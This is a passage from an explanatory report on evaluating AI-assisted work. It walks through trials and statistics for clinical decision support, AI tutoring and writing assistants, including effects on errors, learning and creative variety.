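Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool called AI Consult in live care before the randomised trial described below. When a clinician records a diagnosis or a treatment, a language model checks the notes in the background and warns about possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool. The study was far larger than a typical pilot, but like a pilot it revealed a problem with adoption. Clinicians did not take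 full advantage of AI Consult until Penda fitted it to their workflow and actively encouraged them to use it.

### The randomised trial in Kenya

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which used GPT-4o. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

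Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The adjusted estimate favours the AI although the raw rate was slightly higher with it, probably because the clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two arms. For example, one clinic had 329 patients in the AI arm and 24 in the control arm, while another had 90 and 585. The raw comparison is therefore partly a comparison between clinics. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

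| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI | Share of control patients | Share of AI patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 3.0% | 2.4% | 25% | 75% |
| Clinic B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 75% | 25% |
| Both | 1.5% | 2.0% | 100% | 100% |

The AI reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet the AI arm does worse overall. Adjusting for clinic and clinical officer was the right approach in the Kenyan trial, but the interval is still consistent with no effect.

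The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer failures to one more. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 10,780 patients per arm by the two-arm formula used earlier, before any allowance for clustering. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

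The notes were clearly better with the AI. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they would judge the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high when the AI was used. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the experts were judging a record that the AI had helped to correct, so these results are weaker evidence of better care than they look, though Agweyu and colleagues regard them as strong evidence. With the AI, a clinical officer may have written a fuller note about the same examination.

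Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts, its most serious warnings. They rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response justified in only 284 cases. The officers seem to have relied on the AI too little rather than too much, so presenting the alerts better might help patients more than improving the model would.

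Michigan Public (2026) reports that a Penda clinician referred a child to a specialist after a warning from AI Consult. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis. Such cases are compatible with the trial's result if they are rare, or if most patients recover whatever the clinician does.

Independent reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to the AI. But Agweyu and colleagues note that they set no safety limit in advance and could not rule out rare harms. The tool cost about four cents per patient, and antibiotic costs fell by about 15 cents. These figures exclude the cost of building and running the system.

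### MASAI and the wait for interval cancers

MASAI shows how a trial can release its results in stages. The researchers first checked safety among 80,033 women. With AI support, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. A clear fall in detection at this point would have been a reason to stop the trial. In the full trial, radiologists detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

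Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not necessarily better for patients. The trial therefore also followed women for interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The rates given in the first section were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial's margin allowed the rate with AI to be up to 20% higher, and the result met it only narrowly, because the confidence interval extended to a rate 18% higher.

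With AI, radiologists found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. Some might have come to light later, and others might never have needed treatment. The same issue affects the sensitivity figure:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

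If interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 per 1,000, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78% (6.4/8.16), solely because radiologists found more cancers. This increase accounts for about two thirds of the reported gain.

Gommers and colleagues report some reassuring results. Sensitivity was higher with AI for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which are less likely to become dangerous. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), although the trial did not test these differences for significance. It also did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The last women joined in December 2022 and the interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026, so a hospital that wants this kind of evidence may have to wait three years and then decide whether it still applies to the current software.

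### Language models and physicians' diagnoses

Trials of language models for diagnosis have mostly used written cases, so they are closer to reader studies than to MASAI. In 2024, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The adjusted difference between the two groups of physicians was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one is possible.

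The trial did not test why physicians gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or rejected correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. GPT-4 did raise physicians' scores in the trial of patient-care tasks mentioned earlier, which Goh and colleagues published in 2025. The 92 physicians scored about 6.5 points higher with it, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. The two trials used different tasks and different physicians, so they don't show that doctors had become better at using AI.

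*Augmentation or erosion?* describes another trial, which tested how wrong advice affected 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training. Those given suggestions with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given suggestions with no planted errors. The training therefore did not prevent over-reliance. The trial could not show whether training reduced over-reliance, because it had no untrained group.

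The 2026 ALLIANCE trial shows how much an evaluation's result depends on the control group. In the trial, 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after consulting either a certified AI tool or conventional search tools (Yesil Science, *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy*, 2026).

| | AI tool | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first diagnosis before | 22.2% | 23.3% |
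| Correct first diagnosis after | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Without the search group, the 11-point gain would have seemed to depend on the AI, when physicians could gain as much by looking things up. Reaching similar accuracy in less than half the time is still useful if doctors spend the saved time well, so Yesil Science's warning that the tool only speeds up confident mistakes seems too harsh. However, two thirds of the first diagnoses were still wrong.

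Some prominent studies compare AI with doctors but don't test doctors using AI. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who was getting worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, while the AI correctly suggested a complication of lupus, based on the patient's records. This case suggests that the AI could help, but it doesn't show how often doctors would accept such suggestions or how they would respond to wrong ones.

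### Microsoft's study in *Science*

Microsoft's study of October 2026 also compares AI with doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, coordinates a simulated panel of medical experts. The system decides what to ask about the patient, orders tests, and revises its hypotheses as results arrive, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), describes how the researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. A language model has the full case and reveals a finding only when the doctor or the AI asks for it. This is more realistic than providing the whole case at the start, but it involves no patients.

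| Share of diagnoses correct | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47% on a second set of more typical emergency cases. The physicians were a comparison group, and the published accounts describe no arm in which they worked with MAI-DxO. The results therefore measure neither augmentation nor synergy.

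The tools available to physicians also affect the comparison. In the 2025 version, 21 doctors working without textbooks, search engines or colleagues solved 19.9% of the cases, while the AI solved 85%, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. When doctors could use references, the AI's advantage fell from more than four times to just over twice. Specialists would probably narrow it further. They normally handle such cases but did not take part, according to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report also says that much of the system's performance comes from the underlying models, and that the way the system coordinates them improves it.

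Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians make independently. That would test the system on real patients, much as silent running does. To find out whether it helps physicians, the study would need another arm in which they see its assessment before they decide.

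### Time, burnout and errors in notes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, which the doctor then corrects. Diagnostic accuracy is the wrong main outcome for such a tool. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. One scribe reduced the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and the other had no significant effect. *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports that both scribes improved some measures of burnout but also produced clinically significant inaccuracies.

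Doctors used the more effective scribe in only about 30% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, it was about 32% per visit (9.5% / 0.30). Using the scribe for every patient might save less per visit, since doctors probably chose the visits where it worked best. The 9.5% figure is more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to buy the scribe, unless the hospital has a way to increase use.

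The burnout scores are open to doubt because doctors knew whether they had a scribe, and relief at having a new tool may fade. The error results depend on doctors noticing mistakes, and they may notice fewer when they no longer write the notes themselves. A stronger test would check a sample of signed notes, some written with a scribe and some without, against recordings of the consultations. It would count wrong doses and missing symptoms separately from harmless slips.

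Time sometimes matters directly to the patient, as in stroke treatment. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a stepped-wedge trial at four stroke centres in which software that detects blocked brain arteries shortened the time to the start of treatment by about 11 minutes. The 243 patients treated were too few to tell whether they recovered better. The software came with a group messaging system, which may account for some of the time saved.

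### Monitoring after adoption

A hospital should keep checking an AI system after adopting it, because the results of an old trial may no longer hold after a new model version, a change in the patients or a new way of recording data. It should track the system's accuracy, its use and the share of its advice that staff reject, and decide in advance what result would make it switch the system off.

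Monitoring accuracy gets harder once staff act on the output. Suppose 100 sepsis alerts include 20 patients who would develop sepsis without treatment, and early antibiotics prevent it in 8 of them. Only 12 of the 100 alerts will look correct in the records, so the tool will seem less accurate because treatment prevented the other 8 cases. A hospital could withhold a small random share of alerts to measure their effect, but only while it is uncertain whether the alerts help. Otherwise, it could introduce each update on randomly chosen wards first and compare patients' outcomes there with those on the other wards.

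Doctors may also adopt a tool without waiting for a hospital's approval. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) reports that monthly users of OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, and only 14% concerned diagnosis. Doctors often asked about areas outside their own specialty, where they are probably less able to spot a wrong answer. Trials that test diagnosis on written cases therefore cover a small part of what doctors use AI for. Further trials of treatment decisions, including ones outside a doctor's specialty, would be more useful.

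## Running the evaluation in education

A hospital can judge an AI tool largely by what happens to patients while doctors use it. In a school, the outcome that counts is what students can do later without the AI, because a teacher sets a page of equations to help students learn, not to get the equations solved. Good work produced with AI may reflect learning, the AI's contribution, or both, so a team has to score assisted work and unaided tests separately.

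### The usual design and its size

The usual trial is a withdrawal test. Researchers give students a pre-test, randomly assign individuals or whole classes to practise with or without AI, then test everyone without it, right after the practice and again after a delay.

The team also has to decide whether to fix how long students study. If students may stop when they finish, the result combines how much they learn per minute with how many minutes they study. Fixing the time isolates learning per minute, but then the trial can't show whether AI makes students study less.

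Education researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SD) of the test scores. For an effect of *d*, with the usual 5% threshold and 80% power,

n = 2 × 7.84 / d² students per group

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes 392 students per group. If the team randomises whole classes of 25 and the intraclass correlation is 0.10, the design effect of 3.4 raises this to about 1,333 students per group, or about 53 classes. Adjusting for pre-test scores can reduce these numbers considerably.

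### Two versions of a mathematics tutor

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised it and then took an exam without books or laptops.

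The experiment split about fifty classes into three groups. The control group practised with a textbook and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, whose hidden instructions contained the correct solution and common mistakes, and told the model to give hints but not the answer. The scores below add each estimated effect to the control group's average.

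| | Control | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with AI in the last two groups | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam, without AI | 32% | 27% | 32% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, or 5.4 points (95% interval of about 1 to 10 points). GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, but students who used it did no better on the exam than students with a textbook (interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better), so the safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm without adding to learning.

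GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had the solutions to the problems, and it withheld them from students. The first difference matters because GPT Base was right 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of 57 practice problems ten times. But the exam loss was not clearly larger on problems where GPT Base made more logical errors, so Bastani and colleagues think the main cause was students using it as a "crutch". Practice scores counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to ask for answers. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but the answers students copied from it would also be right more often.

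### Trials that found gains

A chatbot without safeguards doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half were allowed to use AI, and roughly 70% of those did. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, the AI group scored 7.2 points above the control group's 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 SD.

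A week later, the AI group was still ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 SD. The interval is about −0.3 to 8.1 points, so a lasting gain is likely but not certain. The students also wrote a second essay without AI, and graders rated the AI group's essays 0.24 SD higher. That interval also narrowly includes zero.

The difference from the Turkish result may come from the task. Students practice math by solving equations, which a chatbot can do for them. Someone reading about gene editing may learn more if a chatbot explains the difficult parts. The AI group did spend a larger share of their time reading and searching, and a smaller share writing.

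How students used the AI may matter too. About 9% of the AI users, six or seven people, had it do the work for them. Graders rated their first essays 1.50 SD above the control group's, but rated the essays they wrote without AI a week later 0.14 SD below. The group is tiny and its members chose how to use the AI, but the results show how badly an assisted essay could mislead a teacher about a student's own writing.

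Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, ran a much longer trial of Khanmigo, the AI tutor on the learning platform Khan Academy. Over two school years, they randomly assigned whole grades in 18 Tennessee middle schools to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades continued with their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software. Scores on the district's regular test rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low estimate the gain from a full year of active participation at 0.14 SD and the cost at about $15 per student per year.

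This is good evidence for the programme, but it may be weak evidence about the AI's effect. The gains were similar to those reported in other research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor. Although 96% of students tried Khanmigo, the median student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, but use did not detectably change. To isolate Khanmigo's contribution, a trial would need an arm with the same exercises and no AI.

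*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) included such an arm. The study compared practice software with and without an AI tutor, and with and without a rule that students who made a mistake had to answer three questions in a row correctly. FutureEd, an education think tank, reports that students practised once for 50 minutes and took a test a week later. Those with both the AI and the rule scored about 3 points higher than those with conventional software. The gain was only marginally significant and came mostly from material that students had practised.

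Researchers can also compare an AI tutor with a human one. *StudentBench* (2026) does this for questions from the GRE, a graduate admissions test, and found equivalent gains, meaning they differed by less than 0.25 SD. That is a wide margin for this field. The harm from GPT Base in Turkey was about 0.19 SD, so a tutor that harmful could count as equivalent to a textbook by this standard.

### Leaving the answer available but discouraging its use

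Withholding answers may frustrate weaker students, who can often get them from another chatbot anyway. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried leaving the answers available and telling people what their requests meant for their practice. The 704 participants, all adults in the UK, worked through ten fraction problems online and then took a six-question test without AI.

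The assistant gave hints by default and a complete answer only on request. In two of the four AI groups, participants saw feedback after each problem. The feedback described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on later problems. The researchers also tested a points system, in which a correct answer earned 10 points if the participant had used no AI or only general guidance, and 1 point if they had asked for the complete answer.

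The feedback cut the odds of requesting a complete answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.00). The odds of answering a test question correctly were 1.51 times as high (0.98 to 2.33). Both results counted as significant because the researchers had preregistered one-sided tests, which check for an effect only in the expected direction. On a conventional two-sided test, the improvement in correct answers would narrowly miss significance.

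AI users who received feedback answered about 66% of the test questions correctly, compared with about 60% for AI users who didn't. People who had practised without AI scored 65%. The feedback may therefore have prevented a loss, but there is no sign that it made AI practice better than ordinary practice. Even the loss is uncertain, because people with only the assistant scored 62%, which was not significantly lower than the 65% without AI. Fewer than 40% of the assistant-only group ever asked for a complete answer. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, which also used fractions, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers. Having to ask explicitly may have discouraged many people from getting complete answers.

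The points system didn't significantly reduce requests for complete answers or improve test scores. It mostly made people use the assistant less, including for hints.

### Three ways of building feedback into coursework

University students often ignore AI comments on their drafts. *Making AI-Generated Feedback Matter* (Alsaiari, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) compared three workflows on a platform where students write practice questions and other study material for one another. The study covered 13,037 students and 51,296 pieces of work. Other students rated the finished work from 0 to 5.

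| Workflow | Semester | Drafts edited after AI feedback or help | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed list of AI comments | First, 2025 | 14.1% | 4.19 |
| No automatic comments, but an optional AI assistant | Second, 2025 | 0.1% | 4.24 |
| AI comments, with a prompt to select some and discuss them with the AI | First, 2026 | 26.2% | 4.33 |

The clearest finding is that students opened the optional assistant for only about 1% of drafts, which fits the low use of Khanmigo. A school can't assume that students will use an AI tutor just because it is on the screen.

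The advantage of the third workflow is less certain because each workflow ran in a different semester with different students, and the third used a newer AI model. The researchers also counted any later edit in the third workflow, but for the fixed list they counted only an edit made immediately after the comments.

The ratings are also hard to interpret. Work from the second semester scored 0.05 points higher than work from the first, even though almost nobody in the second used the AI. Cohorts can therefore differ by that much for other reasons, and the third workflow's advantage over the fixed list was only 0.14. The analysis of ratings also covered 96% of the work in the first two workflows but only 77% in the third. If the missing work was weaker, the third workflow looks better than it was.

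The study measured whether students revised their work and how good the work was, but not what they learned, because it included no test without AI. A stronger trial would randomly assign the workflows within each course, use the same model throughout, and have every student write a final piece without AI.

Students' activity and the quality of their work can move in different directions. In *From Dialogue to Task*, Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,681 students who had AI assistants on the same platform. After a wrong answer, students who consulted the AI were less likely to try again, but those who did try again were more likely to get the next attempt right. The AI may have helped them, or the students who were still confused may have given up. An evaluation that scored only the next attempt would leave out the students who didn't make one.

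### When the teacher or tutor uses the AI

AI can also advise the person teaching. In the Tutor CoPilot trial (Wang and colleagues, 2025), human tutors received suggestions from a language model while working with students. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the share of students who mastered their topic rose by four percentage points, with the largest gains among students of the least experienced tutors.

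They also describe a trial at five UK secondary schools in which the AI drafted the tutor's messages and an expert checked each one before sending it. Students in these sessions did at least as well as students whose tutors worked without AI. This result applies only to the AI with an expert checking it, so a school that removed the expert would need a new trial.

Teachers may benefit less when they use AI to prepare lessons. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly assigned teachers in a chain of Turkish schools to receive an AI tool or work as usual. The trial included 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, according to FutureEd. Most teachers used AI to create lecture material, syllabuses and exercises. Their students' intrinsic motivation fell by 0.11 SD, and students found the courses less enjoyable and interesting. Sungu told FutureEd that teachers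 may have let the AI replace their own work with very little interaction, which made the material worse. The drop in motivation is concerning, but it doesn't establish that students learned less.

Tutors and teachers need their own test with the AI withdrawn, because they may learn how to explain fractions from its suggestions, or may stop thinking of explanations themselves.

### Faults that can change the result

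Each exam problem in the Turkish trial closely resembled a practice problem that students had just worked on. This makes the harm from GPT Base more striking, but a gain on such a test would be less impressive, because students could get it by remembering the steps. A better test mixes familiar problems with ones that need the same idea in a new form. Human and AI tutors should not see the test in advance, and *StudentBench* kept its final test from the AI tutors.

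Students may also use AI when they aren't supposed to. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the AI group was 9.6 percentage points more likely to admit breaking the rules on the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the immediate gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. On the test a week later, no one admitted breaking the rules and the supervisors saw no violations, so the delayed result is more trustworthy in this respect. In a trial that lasts months, the control group can also use AI at home.

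A short follow-up can miss both harm and benefit. The Turkish exam and the fraction test came straight after practice, and the other two experiments retested students after only a week. The Khanmigo trial lasted two years, but students were still using the programme, so its main result doesn't show how much they would remember after losing access to it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers almost three years of mathematics practice on a commercial platform after ChatGPT appeared, and reports that students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. It did not use random assignment, so other causes are harder to rule out.

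Dropout is a particular problem when students take part voluntarily. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor for GCSE science, students with the tutor scored 0.33 SD higher on the final test than those who revised as usual. But 27.7% of the AI group and 33.2% of the control group never took that test. The least favourable assumption is that the extra students who stayed in the AI group were its best scorers, who would make up 7.6% (5.5/72.3) of those tested in that group. If scores are roughly normally distributed, removing the top 7.6% lowers the group's average by about 0.16 SD, which would still leave about half the effect.

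Students can also leave a programme because it worked. In Tennessee, those whose scores improved enough left the remedial sessions. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the analysis, since dropping them would have removed some of the AI group's successes. Among students still in the sessions, the AI group had started 0.09 SD behind the control group, a significant gap that wasn't there in the full sample. Dropping the students who left hardly changed the estimated effect here, but it could in a programme with larger gains.

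Students often misjudge how much AI has taught them. In Turkey, students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had, and students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the delayed test. The control group guessed that it would have added 25.5 points. The AI group's average guess was 3.0, close to the measured gain of 3.9, so using the tool may correct some of the optimism.

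## Running the evaluation in creative work

A short story has no single correct version, so a team testing a writing assistant needs measures other than the number of correct answers. It also can't use the reliance measures described earlier, because they depend on knowing when the AI was wrong.

| Outcome | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Ratings by readers who don't know which works involved AI | Readers disagree with one another |
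| Variety across people | Similarity between works by different people | One score mixes plot, subject and wording |
| Control and authorship | Logs of who wrote what, and questionnaires | Logs miss borrowed ideas, and feelings may not match the logs |
| Later creativity | New tasks without the AI | Short tasks cover only a small part of creativity |

How much variety matters depends on the purpose. A company that needs one good slogan may not care whether the rejected ones were all alike, but a magazine that prints fifty stories does care whether the stories are alike.

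### Better stories that are more alike

The best-known early experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. The researchers randomly gave writers no AI, the option to request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or the option to request up to five. Writers couldn't chat with the model or paste its ideas into their stories. Another 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales.

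Stories by writers with access to one AI idea got novelty ratings 5.4% higher than stories written without AI, and access to five ideas raised the difference to 8.1%. Usefulness ratings were 3.7% higher with one idea and 9.0% higher with five. These ratings covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a published book. Writers who had scored low on a word test of creativity gained the most, and those who had scored high gained almost nothing.

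The stories written with AI were also more like one another. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised the average by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. Both increases were small, at about a tenth of the range of scores among stories written without AI. The stories were also more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers started from an idea and stayed close to it.

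### Rating quality

Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the arms, so self-assessment would not have shown the gain in quality. Outside readers are a better choice, as long as they rate each story before learning whether its writer had AI, as they did in this experiment.

Each story also needs several readers. If the ratings of any two readers have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* readers is

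reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.3, the reliability is 0.30 for one reader, 0.63 for four and 0.84 for twelve. Doshi and Hauser had about twelve readers per story. They report a reliability of 0.92 for their novelty score, but that figure describes how closely the answers to three questions (how novel, original and rare a story was) agreed. Readers could disagree completely about a story and still each give consistent answers to all three.

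Readers may also reward qualities other than creativity, such as length. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found that longer stories received higher creativity ratings, and they adjusted for this. Overall ratings reveal little about what is wrong with a story. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) points out that such ratings can't show whether AI fiction seems flat because its topics are predictable, its emotions are muted or its style is uniform.

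### Measuring variety

To compare stories, researchers usually have a language model turn each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that stories with similar content or style get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each write a story without AI, and three other people each write one with it.

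| Pair | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| First and second writer | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| First and third writer | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Second and third writer | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Mean | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The mean similarity is 0.15 higher with AI. A test of whether that difference could be chance can't treat the three pairs in each arm as separate measurements, because the pairs share writers. Ana's story is in two of the three pairs, so if she had written something stranger, both similarities would have changed. The problem grows with the size of the study, because the number of pairs rises faster than the number of writers. Fifty writers, for example, form 1,225 pairs.

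One solution, the jackknife, is to leave out one writer at a time and see how much the mean changes. Without Ana the mean is 0.40, without Ben 0.35, and without Cleo 0.30. If *mᵢ* is the mean without writer *i*, and *m* is the average of these means, then

standard error = √[(n − 1)/n × Σ(mᵢ − m)²] = √(2/3 × 0.005) ≈ 0.058

Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.029, half as large, and the difference between the arms would be 3.7 standard errors. With the larger standard error, the difference is 1.8 standard errors, which doesn't look conclusive. Another solution is the bootstrap, which draws writers at random with replacement many times and recalculates the mean each time, ignoring pairs that match a story with itself. Both methods have to keep everything by the same writer together.

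*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) uses the jackknife for this reason. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average of the others in its arm but treated the resulting scores as independent, so they probably understated the uncertainty in their results.

Results also depend on the similarity measure. Jo and Raghavan chose eleven in advance, seven based on embeddings and four on wording. In their story experiment, AI users' final stories were hardly more alike in wording than stories written without AI, but most embedding measures still showed a difference. Embedding scores can also change when only the wording does. When Li and colleagues had AI revise its own stories, measured variety rose slightly, although the AI had mostly paraphrased and kept the plots the same.

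### What later experiments found

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies. The work of people using AI was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than that of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied. The estimate for variety is based on only six effect sizes, including Doshi and Hauser's.

Most early experiments restricted how people could use the AI. Jo and Raghavan instead let people prompt a GPT-5 model freely while they wrote short stories (200 people) or product pitches for a camera (400 people). They paid half the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality. The AI's first drafts were very similar to one another, and many of its stories opened with the narrator waking up. People then edited the drafts or asked for changes, which removed much of the similarity.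 Even so, the AI users' final texts were significantly more alike than texts written without AI in 19 of 28 comparisons.

In the pitch experiment, AI users offered a bonus for originality wrote more varied texts than other AI users on six of the seven embedding measures, though still less varied than people writing alone. The bonus had no significant effect in the story experiment. Competition may also have contributed to the difference, because only the most original quarter could win the originality bonus, while anyone who met the standard could win the other. An experiment that pays everyone a flat fee may therefore overstate how similar AI users' work becomes when they have a reason to stand out.

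Li and colleagues studied where in the writing process a person adds the most variety. Each story passed through a chain of planning, writing and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a separate copy of GPT-4 Turbo at each step. All-AI chains received higher creativity ratings than all-human ones (5.10 against 4.35 out of 7) but had much less variety (0.19 against 0.53). Variety was measured as 1 minus the average similarity. They then gave one role in an AI chain to people.

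| Role given to people | Variety of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing | 0.21 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Revising | 0.40 |

Feedback from people added almost nothing, which is a warning to publishers that plan to keep editors only as reviewers. Planning seems the best compromise because stories revised by people had the lowest average creativity rating, although creativity did not differ significantly between the four roles.

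The measured gap between human and AI variety may be somewhat too large. The researchers removed 40 of 467 stories, some because participants had used AI and others because several people had submitted nearly the same story about a dragon and a world without pain. The researchers suspected that the repeated stories came from an outside source, and they were probably right, but removing them also makes the human set look more varied.

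### Who wrote it, and who feels they did

Software can log every prompt, reply and edit, so a team can estimate how much of a text came from the AI. Jo and Raghavan break the final text into short runs of consecutive words and calculate

adoption = runs that first appeared in an AI reply / all runs in the final text

A run of text doesn't count as the AI's if the user had already typed it in the prompt. In the pitch experiment, median adoption was 87% when the bonus was for quality and 67% when it was for originality. In the story experiment, people with low adoption wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. But they chose how much of the AI's text to keep, so they may have been more independent writers anyway. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

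Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, instead calculate adoption as the share of the AI's text that ends up in the essay. If a writer requests four different drafts and submits one unchanged, adoption is 100% by the first measure but about 25% by this one. The first measure is better for claims about who wrote the final text. Neither measure captures an idea that a writer takes from the AI and rewords, although both teams also used embeddings to look for paraphrase.

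To study how writers' feelings changed as they worked, Park and colleagues gave 302 people up to 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay with GPT-4.1. Before each new prompt, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could do the task alone (self-efficacy) and how much they trusted the AI to support them. On average, self-efficacy fell by about 0.12 points per exchange and trust rose by 0.11.

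Participants varied widely around the average. Self-efficacy stayed roughly stable for 57% of them, fell by at least two points for 27%, and fell and then recovered for 11%. Those whose self-efficacy fell asked the AI to edit their text more often than the stable group did, used more of its text, and afterwards felt less like the author and less in control. Those who recovered asked for feedback more often than those who didn't.

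It isn't clear whether handing over the editing weakens people's confidence or people who are losing confidence hand over more. There was also no arm without AI, and a timed essay might lower anyone's confidence. The starting question was about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this particular essay, so some of the fall may come from seeing the task. Participants started at about 6 out of 7 for self-efficacy, so their ratings had more room to fall than to rise. About 19% said that the repeated ratings had distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. A stronger study would include people who write without AI and would ask some participants for ratings only at the start and end.

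### Creativity after the AI is gone

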